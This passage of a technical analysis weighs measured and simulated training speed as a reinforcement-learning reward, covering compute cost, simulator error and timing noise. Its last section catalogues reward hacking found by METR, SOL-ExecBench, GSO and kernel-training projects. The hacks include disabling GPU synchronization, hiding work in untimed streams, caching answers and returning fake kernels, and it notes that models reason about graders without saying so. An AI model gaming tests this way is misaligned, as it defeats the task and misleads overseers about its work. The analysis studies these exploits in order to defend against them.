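The last factor is the share of GPU time that the faster recipe saves. A 164% gain in speed saves 62% of the time, so on 64 GPUs the MiniMax-M2 job saves about 950 GPU-hours per day. The average campaign used 203 GPU-hours, which the job saves in 0.2 days. A GLM-4.5 job takes a little under a day to save the GPU-hours its search used, and a Llama-3.1-405B job takes about two days.

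These figures exclude the language model fee, which was about $58 per campaign on MiniMax-M2 and $112 on GLM-4.5. They also exclude Mixtral-8x22B, where three campaigns used an average of 173 GPU-hours each and found nothing. Still, such losses are small for a job that will run for weeks.

Training a policy is worthwhile only if it saves more GPU-hours across later jobs than it uses. Those savings have to be counted relative to an untrained agent, since ATTUNE already gets its gains without any weight updates. Suppose the trained agent's recipes need 5% fewer GPU-hours than the untrained agent's, which is a guess because nobody has measured it. The GPU-hours used for forty updates at the MiniMax-M2 rate would then be recovered after 72 million GPU-hours of training. A developer with 100,000 GPUs would reach that total in 30 days, and a team with 128 GPUs in about 64 years.

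So whether premise 3 holds for whole jobs depends on who is paying. The largest developers could afford to train an agent on 64-GPU jobs, and could easily afford jobs that fit on one server. But training on these jobs only makes sense if the skill carries over to the jobs where the savings are, which is premise 5.

### Fewer measurements per update

The simplest way to reduce the compute is to have the agent submit one recipe per rollout without testing anything first. One update then needs 512 launches instead of 5,120, or about 9,000 GPU-hours at the MiniMax-M2 rate. But the agent would only practice guessing good recipes, not diagnosing and fixing slow runs.

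Attempts at the same task can also share results. When OptiCo proposed a recipe it had already run in the same campaign, Amazon's software returned the old measurement at no charge. Eight rollouts on one job could share measurements in the same way. This would help most when the agent keeps proposing the same recipes, which would also mean it isn't exploring much.

A developer could measure a fixed set of recipes in advance and use the stored speeds as rewards. Dong and colleagues have published suitable measurements of 348 configurations across 23 model settings on Huawei's Ascend chips. That is only about 15 configurations per setting, and an agent trained this way could never be rewarded for a recipe outside the measured set.

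*AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains agents to configure language-model experiments in an environment where the best configuration for each training task is known. With reinforcement learning alone, the agent often settled on a configuration that was better than similar ones but not the best, and it also started making format errors. The researchers switched to fine-tuning on successful attempts. For tasks where every attempt had failed, they cut off the end of the best attempt and had a language model continue it toward the known best configuration, which nobody has for a new training job.

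Another option is to screen out weak candidates before measuring them fully. GEPA, one of the search programs that Cheng and colleagues tested, tries each new candidate on a few examples and runs the full evaluation only if the results on those examples improve. Screening would save less for training jobs, because even a very short test has to start up the whole job.

Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, propose screening candidates without any test run. They use AI agents to write data systems such as key-value stores. Benchmarking one candidate with different numbers of threads took about four hours, so the search went on for weeks. They expect better models to need fewer rounds but not to shorten the benchmark, since warm-up and steady-state measurement take the same time whoever wrote the code.

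Zheng and colleagues propose to solve this with a "pre-critic", a language model that reads the candidate's code and decides whether it is worth benchmarking. The pre-critic doesn't see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code, so it is less likely to be swayed by it. They have not yet tested this, and they point out that passing a bad candidate wastes four hours, while rejecting a good one can lose a breakthrough.

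In reinforcement learning, a recipe that a pre-critic rejected would still need a reward. If that reward were low, the agent would learn to write recipes that the pre-critic accepts. The reward would then depend partly on a language model's assessment, which a verifiable reward is meant to avoid.

### When attempts take unequal time

Long measurements can also distort what the agent learns. If the learner waits for every attempt to finish before it updates the weights, one slow attempt leaves the other machines idle. Many systems therefore train asynchronously. Workers run attempts in parallel, and the learner updates the weights with whatever results have come in. Quick attempts come back more often, so they contribute to more updates.

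Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, observed this when they trained a model with 3 billion weights to write programs that train small predictors for Kaggle competitions. Running time was not part of the reward, yet on a text-classification task the agent settled on a linear model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, while slower programs scored 0.65.

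They explain the bias as follows. Let π(x) be the probability that the agent chooses action x, Δt the time x takes and A its average advantage. In a period of length T, the learner receives about

n = π(x) × T ÷ Δt

samples of x. Each sample pushes the weights by an amount proportional to A, so the total push is proportional to π(x) × A ÷ Δt. If two actions are equally likely and equally good, but one takes 10 minutes and the other 60, the quick one gets six times the push. Yang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by Δt, which cancels the division. In practice they divide Δt by the batch's average running time to keep the updates from getting too large.

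The correction improved the best solutions by 3.85% on average over ordinary PPO. Giving partial credit for steps like loading the data produced a 22% improvement. The agent still drifted toward faster programs, partly because good programs tended to be fast.

The formula for n assumes that each action takes up a share of the workers' time equal to its probability, which isn't true in every asynchronous system. A worker that picks one attempt after another and always finishes them will, in the long run, complete as many 60-minute attempts as 10-minute ones if both are equally likely to be picked. The bias then arises only if the learner drops late results or stops attempts that take too long, which Yang and colleagues also mention as a cause. If the learner eventually uses every result, multiplying by Δt gives slow attempts too much weight.

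That would be a particular problem with a speed reward, because a faster recipe finishes its benchmark sooner. With ATTUNE's average gain on MiniMax-M2, 14 steps take about 3 minutes instead of 9, which cuts the launch from 16.5 minutes to about 11. An attempt with only this launch would get a third less weight than one that left the recipe unchanged. Running each benchmark for a fixed number of minutes instead of steps would mostly avoid this.

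Times also differ between jobs. ATTUNE's campaigns took 3.1 hours on MiniMax-M2 and 6.4 hours on GLM-4.5. If the learner cuts off slow attempts, the agent learns mostly from small jobs and from recipes that crash early, even though a speedup is worth the most on large jobs.

### Simulated speed as a reward

A simulator removes most of the cost by predicting how fast a recipe would run. Dong and colleagues divide the work of training simulators into five stages:

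1. Apply the recipe to the model to find out which operations each part has to perform.
2. Assign those parts to devices.
3. Build a schedule or graph that shows which operations have to wait for which others.
4. Estimate how long each computation and each data transfer takes, from formulas, from timings of real kernels, or from both.
5. Combine these times, allowing for operations that overlap, to get the step time.

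Some simulators also predict memory use.

Yin, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Shard*, used a simulator as the reward for reinforcement learning. They wanted to find the fastest way to split a finished model across GPUs when it answers users, so their work concerns inference, not training. Their policy is a small neural network with no language ability. It looks at the three best configurations so far and proposes another, choosing the batch size, the degrees of tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism, and how to slice each of 12 operations. The simulator returns the throughput, and the reward is

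r = α × throughput + β × (throughput − b)

where b is the best throughput so far and α and β are positive constants. Configurations that break a rule, such as a limit on response time, get a large negative reward.

The second term, which resembles a bonus for setting a record, has little effect on which configurations the policy learns to choose. The formula can be rewritten as (α + β) × throughput − β × b, and b is the same for every configuration the policy might propose next, so the term only scales the rewards and shifts them all by the same amount.

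The search made 4,000 simulator calls in under 10 minutes. If each real launch used as many GPU-hours as in the MiniMax-M2 case, 4,000 of them would take about 70,000 GPU-hours. The best configurations the search found were up to 2.76 times as fast as those from a random walk with the same budget, and up to 6% faster than the best ones that follow the slicing rules of Megatron-LM, a widely used framework.

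The paper's abstract attributes these results to H100 clusters, but according to the setup section, they come from the team's own simulator of that hardware. The simulator is based on the roofline model, in which either arithmetic or data traffic limits an operation's speed. Yin and colleagues checked the simulator against one of Megatron-LM's standard configurations, but they report no real run of the configurations their policy found, so a 6% gain could be a simulation error.

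### How accurate simulators are

Published error rates for training simulators vary widely. *SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for large training clusters, and its abstract reports that the simulator matches real results to 98.1% on average. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026), which presents a competing system, measured an average error of 77.2% for SimAI on large mixture-of-experts jobs. It attributes part of the error to SimAI's workload files, which leave out the waiting that pipeline parallelism causes. For another simulator, Phantora, it found an error of 12% in typical cases and 64% with short texts. Both groups had an interest in their results, but they also tested different jobs, and a simulator's accuracy can vary greatly with the kind of job.

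Dong and colleagues, whose comparison includes no simulator of their own, tested one called vTrain. They gave it measurements from ten configurations of a model with 1.8 billion weights, then had it predict the step times of others. On six test configurations, its average error was 1.86% and it ranked all six correctly. This is encouraging, but six configurations of one small model are a limited test.

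A training job can be slow for reasons outside its recipe. *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling* (2026) ran pairs of jobs on the same servers, giving each job its own GPUs. Steps still took longer than when a job ran alone, mainly because the jobs competed for the network. A simulator that models each job in isolation misses this slowdown.

For a reward, the size of the error matters less than whether it differs between recipes. If a simulator overestimates every recipe's throughput by 20%, the group-relative advantages don't change. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that an error cancels when it affects two designs equally, but can reverse their order when it affects one more than the other.

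### Why a trained policy finds the errors

Choosing the best of many predictions favors those that are too high. If 1,000 recipes are equally fast and the simulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5%, the recipe with the highest predicted speed will look about 16% faster than average, entirely because of error. A real launch would reveal the error, but a policy that trains only on the simulator never runs one.

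Systematic errors are worse because a policy can learn to exploit them on every job. According to Dong and colleagues, neither vTrain nor SimAI predicts memory use. A simulator like that would reward an agent for turning off recomputation and every other memory-saving setting, since each slows training, and many of the resulting recipes would crash on real GPUs.

Ignoring idle time in the simulator would have a similar effect. Suppose one recipe uses eight pipeline stages and eight microbatches, so its GPUs are idle 47% of the time, while another has no pipeline and spends 20% of its time on communication. If nothing else slows them down, the first runs at 53% of full speed and the second at 80%. A simulator that counts communication but not pipeline idling would predict 100% for the first and 80% for the second, so each update would push the agent further toward the slower recipe.

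A capable agent might notice that a prediction looks wrong. Hwang and colleagues tested this on 13 language models by changing one calculation in a simulator of systems that serve language models to users. They built 29 pairs of problems in which the altered simulator recommended the same design for both problems, but the design was right for only one. A model that always followed the recommendation would score 50%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost as well as they did with the correct simulator. The other models did less well, including GPT-6 Sol at 66% and Grok 4.7 at 67%.

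The test is to find the design that is actually best, but a flawed simulator gives the highest reward to the design with the highest predicted speed. Greater ability doesn't solve this problem, because an agent that understood the flaw could exploit it to score higher.

Some real measurement helps. Dong and colleagues evaluate simulators partly by how well the best recipe on a shortlist performs when run, which is more forgiving than requiring every speed prediction to be correct. A training setup could similarly use the simulator to screen recipes, then launch the most promising ones and base the reward on their measured speeds. With one launch for every ten recipes, an update would still take about 9,000 GPU-hours at the MiniMax-M2 figure. Projecting from a few GPUs to a large cluster, as *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* does, takes even less compute, but the projections are only as good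 as their assumptions about how speed changes with scale.

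## Noise in the measurements

Timing a real launch avoids a simulator's errors but introduces random ones. *A Readiness-Driven Runtime for Pipeline-Parallel Training under Runtime Variability* (2026) reports that timings varied across 300 repeats of one training procedure with the same model, data and hardware. Premise 1, that a program can check whether a change makes training faster, therefore depends on how large the change's effect on speed is compared with this noise.

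### Why the same recipe runs at different speeds

One cause of noise is the GPU's clock, which slows with heat and power use. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran identical matrix multiplications 1,000 times on a typical GPU from Meta's data centers. The duration varied by 0.98% to 6.46%, depending on the test, and heat accounted for 76% of the clock changes.

The input data can also affect measured speed. A circuit uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1, so multiplying varied numbers draws more power than multiplying zeros and can slow the processor's clock. A benchmark on artificial data may therefore run at a different speed from the same job on real text. Fan and colleagues control for this by giving every candidate the same texts in the same order.

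GPUs of the same model also differ in speed, because manufacturing isn't perfectly uniform and some spots in a data center are warmer than others. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports an average variation of 8% and a maximum of 22% on five computing clusters, with a few GPUs taking 1.5 times as long as the median one. Golden and colleagues compared more than 20,000 GPUs and found variation of 1.64% to 14.04%. According to *PAL* (2024), slow GPUs stay slow, so rerunning a job on the same machines doesn't average this error away. *GEM* (2026) found that the gap between GPUs in one server widened with larger batches, which draw more power. Some recipe changes may therefore change the noise as well as the speed.

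Whole jobs vary less in speed than single GPUs do, partly because each step waits for the slowest GPU and almost any set of 64 GPUs includes a few slow ones. But one very slow GPU can slow the entire job, by an amount that depends on its pipeline stage. Golden and colleagues found that putting a GPU running at only 1,200 MHz in the worst stage instead of the best one made the job's slow steps up to 11 percentage points slower.

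Jobs on a shared cluster also compete for the network. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that traffic within a server or switch is mostly unaffected, while traffic between distant groups of machines can slow down severely. Spreading a job's servers evenly over the switches can cut the average slowdown several-fold, but it doesn't reduce variation caused by unstable communication software.

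Finally, the first steps of a run are slow while the software warms up, so Fan and colleagues leave them out of the score.

Each baseline recipe was run at least five times on different sets of servers to measure the remaining noise. The relative standard deviation was 0.49% for GLM-4.5, 0.95% for both MiniMax-M2 and Mixtral-8x22B, and 1.29% for Llama-3.1-405B. Five runs give only a rough estimate. If MiniMax-M2 had just five, its true relative standard deviation could plausibly be between 0.6% and 2.7%.

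A standard deviation can also hide rare, large errors. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) covers 282 measurements of trained models answering prompts, with three launches each. Throughput typically varied by 0.4% across launches. In seven cases it varied by more than 5%, with two launches agreeing closely and the third 9–19% off.

Noise also grows with the size of the job. Golden and colleagues found a median step time of 19.3 seconds on a run with more than 64,000 GPUs, but one step in 20 took 21.6 seconds or longer. Even if the steps varied independently, a ten-step average would have a standard deviation of about 2%, twice that of MiniMax-M2.

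### The luckiest of 30 recipes

Suppose an agent runs 30 recipes once each, and all of them are exactly as fast as the baseline. If the errors are normally distributed, the fastest measurement will on average be about two standard deviations above the true speed. At MiniMax-M2's standard deviation of 0.95%, the recipe that measured fastest will on average look about 1.9% faster than it is.

Fan and colleagues guard against this with a noise band of 3% or three standard deviations, whichever is larger. If errors are normal and the baseline is measured precisely, one of the 30 equal recipes would still exceed a 3% band in about 2% of searches. An outlier like those on the desktop machines would easily exceed it.

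The band also hides small real gains. Five independent changes worth 2% each would together make a job 10% faster, but an agent that tests them one at a time would record five ties.

Estimating the band from the baseline assumes that faster recipes are no noisier, which may be wrong. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up whole programs, nine repeats of an unchanged program all came within 2% of its original speed, but an optimized version had a standard deviation of 14.5% in total running time. One likely reason is that a disturbance of fixed length makes up a larger share of a shorter run. ATTUNE's best GLM-4.5 recipe may also have been noisier than its baseline. It processed 1,090 tokens per second per GPU during the search and 1,119 in the final measurement, a difference of 2.7%, while the baseline's standard deviation was only 0.49%.

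As a second safeguard, Fan and colleagues take a final measurement, running the baseline and the chosen recipes at least twice more in a random, interleaved order so that a slow day on the cluster affects them all. This seems worthwhile, because the Mixtral-8x22B baseline was 1.8% slower in the final measurement than in the earlier runs. Any recipe timed in the final measurement would have looked that much worse if compared with the earlier baseline.

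The reward should come from a fresh run made after the agent has chosen its recipe. If the agent could run its recipe ten times and keep the best score, an unchanged recipe would appear about 1.5% faster on average, and the update would reinforce retrying.

### Confirming a small gain

The number of runs needed to confirm a gain depends on the ratio of the noise to the gain. For a true gain δ and a standard deviation σ, each recipe needs about

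n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (σ ÷ δ)²

runs. The first constant limits the chance of accepting a useless change to 5%, and the second ensures that a real gain passes the test 80% of the time. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. The table applies the formula to MiniMax-M2 on 64 GPUs, where each launch takes 17.58 GPU-hours. The last column gives the days of training after which the faster recipe has saved as many GPU-hours as the test used.

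| True gain | Runs of each recipe | GPU-hours for both | Days to recover them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 1,582 | 207 |
| 1% | 12 | 422 | 28 |
| 2% | 3 | 105 | 3.5 |
| 3% | 2 | 70 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 1 | 35 | 0.5 |

Confirming a 1% gain takes twice as many GPU-hours as an average ATTUNE campaign on this model. Large gains are easy to confirm, and most of ATTUNE's successes were well above the noise. But a well-tuned job may have only small gains left, so premise 1 gets weaker as recipes improve.

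Running both recipes on the same servers could reduce the number of runs, because a slow GPU would then slow both of them.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate noise that would be unacceptable to an engineer choosing one recipe for a long run, because it doesn't have to confirm every gain as long as the errors cancel out over many attempts. How well this works depends on how the update uses the rewards.

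### When every attempt is equally fast

Suppose four attempts at a job have no real effect on its speed, and noise alone gives them rewards of 0.991, 0.998, 1.003 and 1.012. The mean is 1.001 and the standard deviation is 0.0077, so the group-relative advantages are −1.31, −0.39, +0.26 and +1.44. In the first section's example, an attempt that made the Llama job 26% faster got an advantage of only +0.85. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore give a lucky timing a larger advantage than a real improvement.

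Over many groups, these random pushes cancel out. But each one adds noise to the update, and ties will become common if the agent learns to find the best recipe every time.

Pass-or-fail rewards don't have this problem, because when every attempt in a group passes, each gets an advantage of zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how three training methods treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO drops groups in which it is zero. DAPO's filter would rarely drop a group scored on raw timings, since they almost never match exactly.

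*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyzes the same effect in a recommendation system whose rewards are averages of people's votes. When the rewards in a group are nearly tied, one vote out of 40 can produce the same advantage as a unanimous vote. The paper treats this as a worst case, because one model trained well despite it. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, rather than each group's, kept training stable, although a 2-billion-weight model did better with per-group division. The final method avoids the problem by using a yes-or-no reward, which counts an item as correct if anyone named it.

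Leaving out the division also works. The lucky attempt's advantage then falls to 0.011, while the attempt with the 26% gain gets 0.42, nearly 40 times as much. Liu and colleagues train Dr. Kernel this way. However, jobs with badly tuned starting recipes then dominate the updates, because their possible gains are much larger.

Another option is to treat every result inside the noise band as a tie. The rewards are then exactly equal, so DAPO's filter can remove the group. CUDA Agent's reward partly does this, because it gives extra points only to kernels that are more than 5% faster than a baseline. However, the agent gets no credit for smaller gains, and a recipe near the threshold passes or fails by luck. Having no band is worse. In *Accelerate Bench*, raising all the baseline times by 1% would give a positive reward to 50 correct submissions that had earned nothing.

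### How much error training tolerates

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of automatic rewards that are sometimes wrong. They find that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop it or make it collapse. For random errors in pass-or-fail rewards, theory predicts that learning slows in proportion to

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

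A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0.

If one MiniMax-M2 recipe is really 1% faster than another and each runs once, the slower one will appear faster about 23% of the time. J is then 0.54, so learning would be about half as fast. If the difference is 5%, the ranking is wrong about once in 10,000 comparisons.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether an error rate of 23% is safe. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of its questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. An 8-billion-weight Llama model collapsed at 30%. How the errors are distributed also matters. In experiments from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reversing the rewards of whole groups up to 15% of the time did little damage, while reversing 10% of individual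 rewards lowered the score by 3 to 4.7 points.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rejects the claim that such training is robust to noise. It argues that supposedly wrong answers in earlier experiments were often right, and that random errors are a poor model of real checkers, which follow fixed rules and so repeat the same mistakes. The second objection is less relevant to timing, where much of the error is random, but it does apply if the same slow server always measures the same kind of job.

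*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) corrects for known error rates by shifting and rescaling the rewards, and comes close to the results of training with error-free rewards. This correction wouldn't help with timing errors that are as often too high as too low. Reducing those errors requires more measurements or better ones.

Errors that a model can trigger are far more harmful. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The next section covers a similar threat, in which an agent learns to interfere with the timer.

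### Better timing and its cost

The best direct evidence on noisy timing rewards comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes training models to write fast solutions to programming-contest problems. The original tests ran for only 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could change the ranking. When the researchers timed unchanged programs on the busy machines that also ran the training, a program's rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points.

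They wrote longer tests, timed programs on isolated machines, and corrected for gradual changes in machine speed. Some of their rewards used a program's rank among human solutions instead of its running time. This rank varied by only about three points across repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

After these and other changes to the training, 30.9% of the larger model's solutions were correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human ones, compared with 13.7% after training on correctness alone. Simply adding running time to the reward had raised this share by only 0.6 points. Better measurement explains only part of the improvement, because the researchers also changed the reward and the training method. Ranking would be harder for training jobs, since few have dozens of published recipes to compare with.

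Li and colleagues have the most elaborate timing protocol among the kernel projects. For each kernel that CUDA-L1 writes, they:

1. reserve a whole GPU, because sharing one makes the timings much noisier;
2. run the kernel and the PyTorch program in pairs, in random order, so that neither always benefits from a warm GPU;
3. repeat this for 30 minutes, which allows tens of thousands to a million rounds;
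4. divide the measured speedups into seven buckets, average each bucket, and discard the result if the variance between buckets exceeds 0.005;
5. take the median of the seven averages;
6. cut the speedup to two decimals, rounding toward 1;
7. repeat the measurement on a second GPU if the speedup is above 3× or more than twice the previous record, and accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10%.

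The variance limit of 0.005 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a kernel whose bucket averages range from about 0.93× to 1.07× could still pass. This makes the second decimal of a result less reliable in the noisiest cases, though most kernels probably stay well within the limit.

The protocol's main drawback is the compute it requires. The previous section assumed one minute per kernel test, for a total of 3,400 GPU-hours over 40 updates. At 30 minutes per test, the same training would take about 100,000 GPU-hours. The protocol wouldn't work for a training job in any case, because ten training steps can take several minutes.

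For whole jobs, taking the median of three launches is a more realistic safeguard. It would have removed every large outlier on the desktop machines, but it requires three times as many launches.

Capping rewards takes no extra compute. Liu and colleagues cap speedups at 3×, partly because larger values are often timing errors. *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, uses the same cap in training a 14-billion-weight Qwen model to write kernels for AMD's MI350X. It also clips any reward more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of the last 100 rewards.

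This clipping can hide real differences in speed. Suppose 90 of the last 100 kernels failed and scored 0, while the other ten scored 2. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the limit is 1.1. Every kernel scoring above 1.1 then gets the same reward, however fast it is. The Stanford project increased the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results but struggled to achieve meaningful speedups. Its report attributes this to the model's limited understanding of the hardware, but the clipping may have contributed.

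### Counting cycles instead of seconds

A deterministic simulator removes timing noise, because the same program always takes the same number of simulated clock cycles. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume) describes a test that Anthropic has used to hire performance engineers, in which applicants speed up code on such a simulator of an imaginary AI chip. More than 1,000 people have taken the test.

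Scores on this test are exact. Claude Sonnet 4.5's best program took 1,548 cycles and Claude Opus 4.5's took 1,487 after 11.5 hours of work, so the 4% improvement is not measurement noise. By contrast, a single measurement of a 4% gain on Llama-3.1-405B would barely exceed ATTUNE's noise band of 3.88%.

However, the score covers only what the simulator models. For a later version of the test, Hume simplified a problem from his own work, that of rearranging data efficiently on a real chip. Opus 4.5 avoided the problem by restructuring the whole computation. That wouldn't have worked for the original problem, so he changed the test to rule it out.

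For a whole training job, some of the variation that a simulator removes matters in practice. For example, a recipe that sends less data between servers may slow down less when the network is crowded, but a cycle count that assumes an empty network would not measure this advantage.

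## Raising the score without speeding up the work

Unlike random timing errors, errors that the agent causes don't cancel out over many attempts, because the updates reinforce them. Obtaining a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is known as reward hacking. On speed tasks it takes three forms:

- The agent falsifies the measurement. The work takes as long as before, but the timer records less of it. For example, the agent replaces the timing function with one that always returns a small number.
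- The agent skips the work. It finds the right answer somewhere, or stores it during an untimed run, and returns it when the clock is running.
- The agent substitutes easier work. For example, it calculates with 16-bit numbers where the task requires 32-bit ones, then converts the result back.

GPU timings are easy to falsify because the main program puts operations in a queue, called a stream, and moves on without waiting for the GPU to finish them. A timer therefore has to wait for the GPU, which is called synchronization. If the agent's code turns off synchronization, or puts work in a second stream that the timer doesn't wait for, a slow kernel appears to take almost no time.

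### A model that cheated in every run

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one task, o3 had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The scoring program timed the script and checked that the final weights were close to those the original script produces. In all 21 runs, o3 tried to prepare the answer beforehand and store it, so that the script would have little left to do.

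A check that compares only the final weights will pass a copy of them, even though it seems stricter than most correctness checks. Of the tasks in METR's tests, the one with this check is the most similar to speeding up a real training job.

On a kernel-writing task, o3 hacked in 6 of 24 runs. In one example, its kernel searched the calling program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also turned off synchronization. In another example, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything the scorer compared it with.

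Both tasks belong to RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which o3 hacked in 39 of 128 runs, or 30%. On HCAST, a much larger set of mostly software tasks, METR found hacking in only 8 of 1,087 runs. o3 may have hacked more often on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder. Hiding the scorer from the agent is therefore a sensible precaution, although an agent trained with reinforcement learning would still learn about the scorer from its rewards.

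Asking o3 not to cheat barely helped. METR tried five prompts for the fine-tuning task, 20 times each. With the original prompt, o3's first response contained a plan to hack in 80% of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" left that rate unchanged. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked o3 to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. It was 70% both when the prompt banned reward hacking and when it said the script would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. With so few attempts, these differences could be due to chance.

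o3 apparently recognized that it was not doing what the user intended. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times.

An independent replication of the fine-tuning task, with a language model as the judge, found that o3 hacked in all ten runs. Telling it that it couldn't copy the reference model made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the hacking to three runs in ten, but rewriting the task as an ordinary request from a colleague brought it back.

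METR's scores weren't used to train o3, so the model must have acquired this tendency earlier, probably from rewards in its original training. An agent may therefore already be inclined to cheat when training on a speed reward begins. However, these rates are for a model from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would cheat.

### Rates on larger benchmarks

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a benchmark from NVIDIA with 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. To produce strong baselines, they had AI agents optimize every problem. They rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking:

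| What the agent did | Form of hacking | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision than the task required | Substituted work | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced functions such as the timer | Falsified measurement | 134 | 3.3% |
| Ran work in a stream that the timer didn't record | Falsified measurement | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored the result and returned it during timing | Skipped work | 67 | 1.6% |
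| Everything else | Mixed | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common exploit, using lower numerical precision, is also the most ambiguous, because some calculations don't need 32-bit precision and a good engineer would use shorter numbers for them. Lin and colleagues allow this if the output stays within tight tolerances, so the 6.4% depends partly on where they set those tolerances. The other rows are less ambiguous, and falsified measurements alone account for about 40% of the rejections. The true hacking rate could also be higher than 14.5%, since the count includes only submissions that the checks caught.

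Some exploits may be accidents. One submission used a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it. The recording pass did the calculation and filled the output with correct results, but the kernel was never passed the stream being recorded. The recording was therefore empty, and the timed replays did nothing. This could be an ordinary programming mistake, but reinforcement learning would reward it as much as a deliberate trick.

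GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries, shows how hacks get past ordinary tests. A detector based on GPT-5 classified about 30% of attempts by models from 2025 as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts. Some examples:

- o3 made Python load a different copy of the NumPy library, so the benchmark never tested the code that o3 was supposed to speed up.
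- Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to check whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, and looked at only three of them. For some lists, the program then returns the wrong rows.
- A Gemini model sped up the creation of certain objects by deleting the code that allowed users to save them. No test covered saving.

GSO counts an attempt as a success only if it reaches 95% of the speedup of an expert's solution. Few hacks were that fast, so they made up only 1–5% of attempts at this threshold. A graded speed reward has no such threshold, so an agent would also earn reward for hacks that fake a small gain.

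### Exploits that appeared during training

Benchmarks measure how often existing models cheat, but reinforcement learning also makes successful cheats more common. The hidden streams that gave CUDA-L1 its false 18-fold speedup appeared in 82 of the 250 kernels. Li and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt wasn't enough to stop the cheating, and they changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish before stopping.

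Their model also reduced the batch size or other dimensions of the task, so there was less to calculate. In other cases, it stored results under the memory address of the input and returned the old result when a new input had the same address. The old result was wrong for the new input, but it sometimes fell within the tolerance of the correctness check.

Another trick, lazy evaluation, returned an object that postponed the calculation until another program used its contents. The correctness check was the first program to do so, and it ran after the timer had stopped, so the output was correct and seemed to take no time. GitHub users, not the researchers, discovered this.

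Baronio and colleagues saw frequent hacking when they trained a model with 7 billion weights, before they switched to the larger model that became Kevin. The small model copied the PyTorch program it was supposed to replace, or added code that fell back on PyTorch when its kernel failed. They attribute this to the model's weakness, because a model that can't write a working kernel can only earn reward by hacking.

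Group-relative training then amplifies these exploits. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and earn 0, while one copies PyTorch and earns 1.3 under Kevin's reward. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation 0.31, so the copy gets an advantage of +3.87. A stronger starting model reduces the problem because legitimate attempts also earn rewards, but it doesn't eliminate the problem, as Kevin's lazy kernels show.

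Tehrani and colleagues list six hacks that they identified while working on GPT-5's kernel training:

1. calling PyTorch's own operation and writing no kernel;
2. calling PyTorch, then passing the result through a kernel that only copies it;
3. adding a kernel that changes nothing, for example by adding zeros;
4. running a real kernel and ignoring its output;
5. placing the kernel in a branch of the program that never runs;
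6. writing a kernel and never calling it.

None of these makes the program faster, but they raise the score because a correct result earns a substantial reward even without a speedup. A fake kernel that runs at 0.8 times the compiler's speed would earn 0.5 out of a possible 1, while a real kernel with a small error earns nothing. An agent can therefore cheat a reward that mixes correctness and speed by faking either the speedup or the kernel itself.

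### Newer models

More capable models find subtler exploits. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes two that no previous model had shown. On the test in which Claude speeds up a small training program, the model noticed that the test called one of the program's functions outside the timed part. It moved all the relevant computation into that function, so the timed part only had to look up the result. On a forecasting task, the model found the grader's test data and trained on it.

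Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup on the training test, mentioned earlier, is real only if Anthropic excluded attempts that used the exploit.

o3 usually described its hacks openly, which made them easy to find. That may be changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, and notes that the model doesn't always put this reasoning into words. It also reports that awareness of the grader increases during training. A model can think about its grader without cheating, but a monitor that only reads the written reasoning could miss the cases in which it does cheat.

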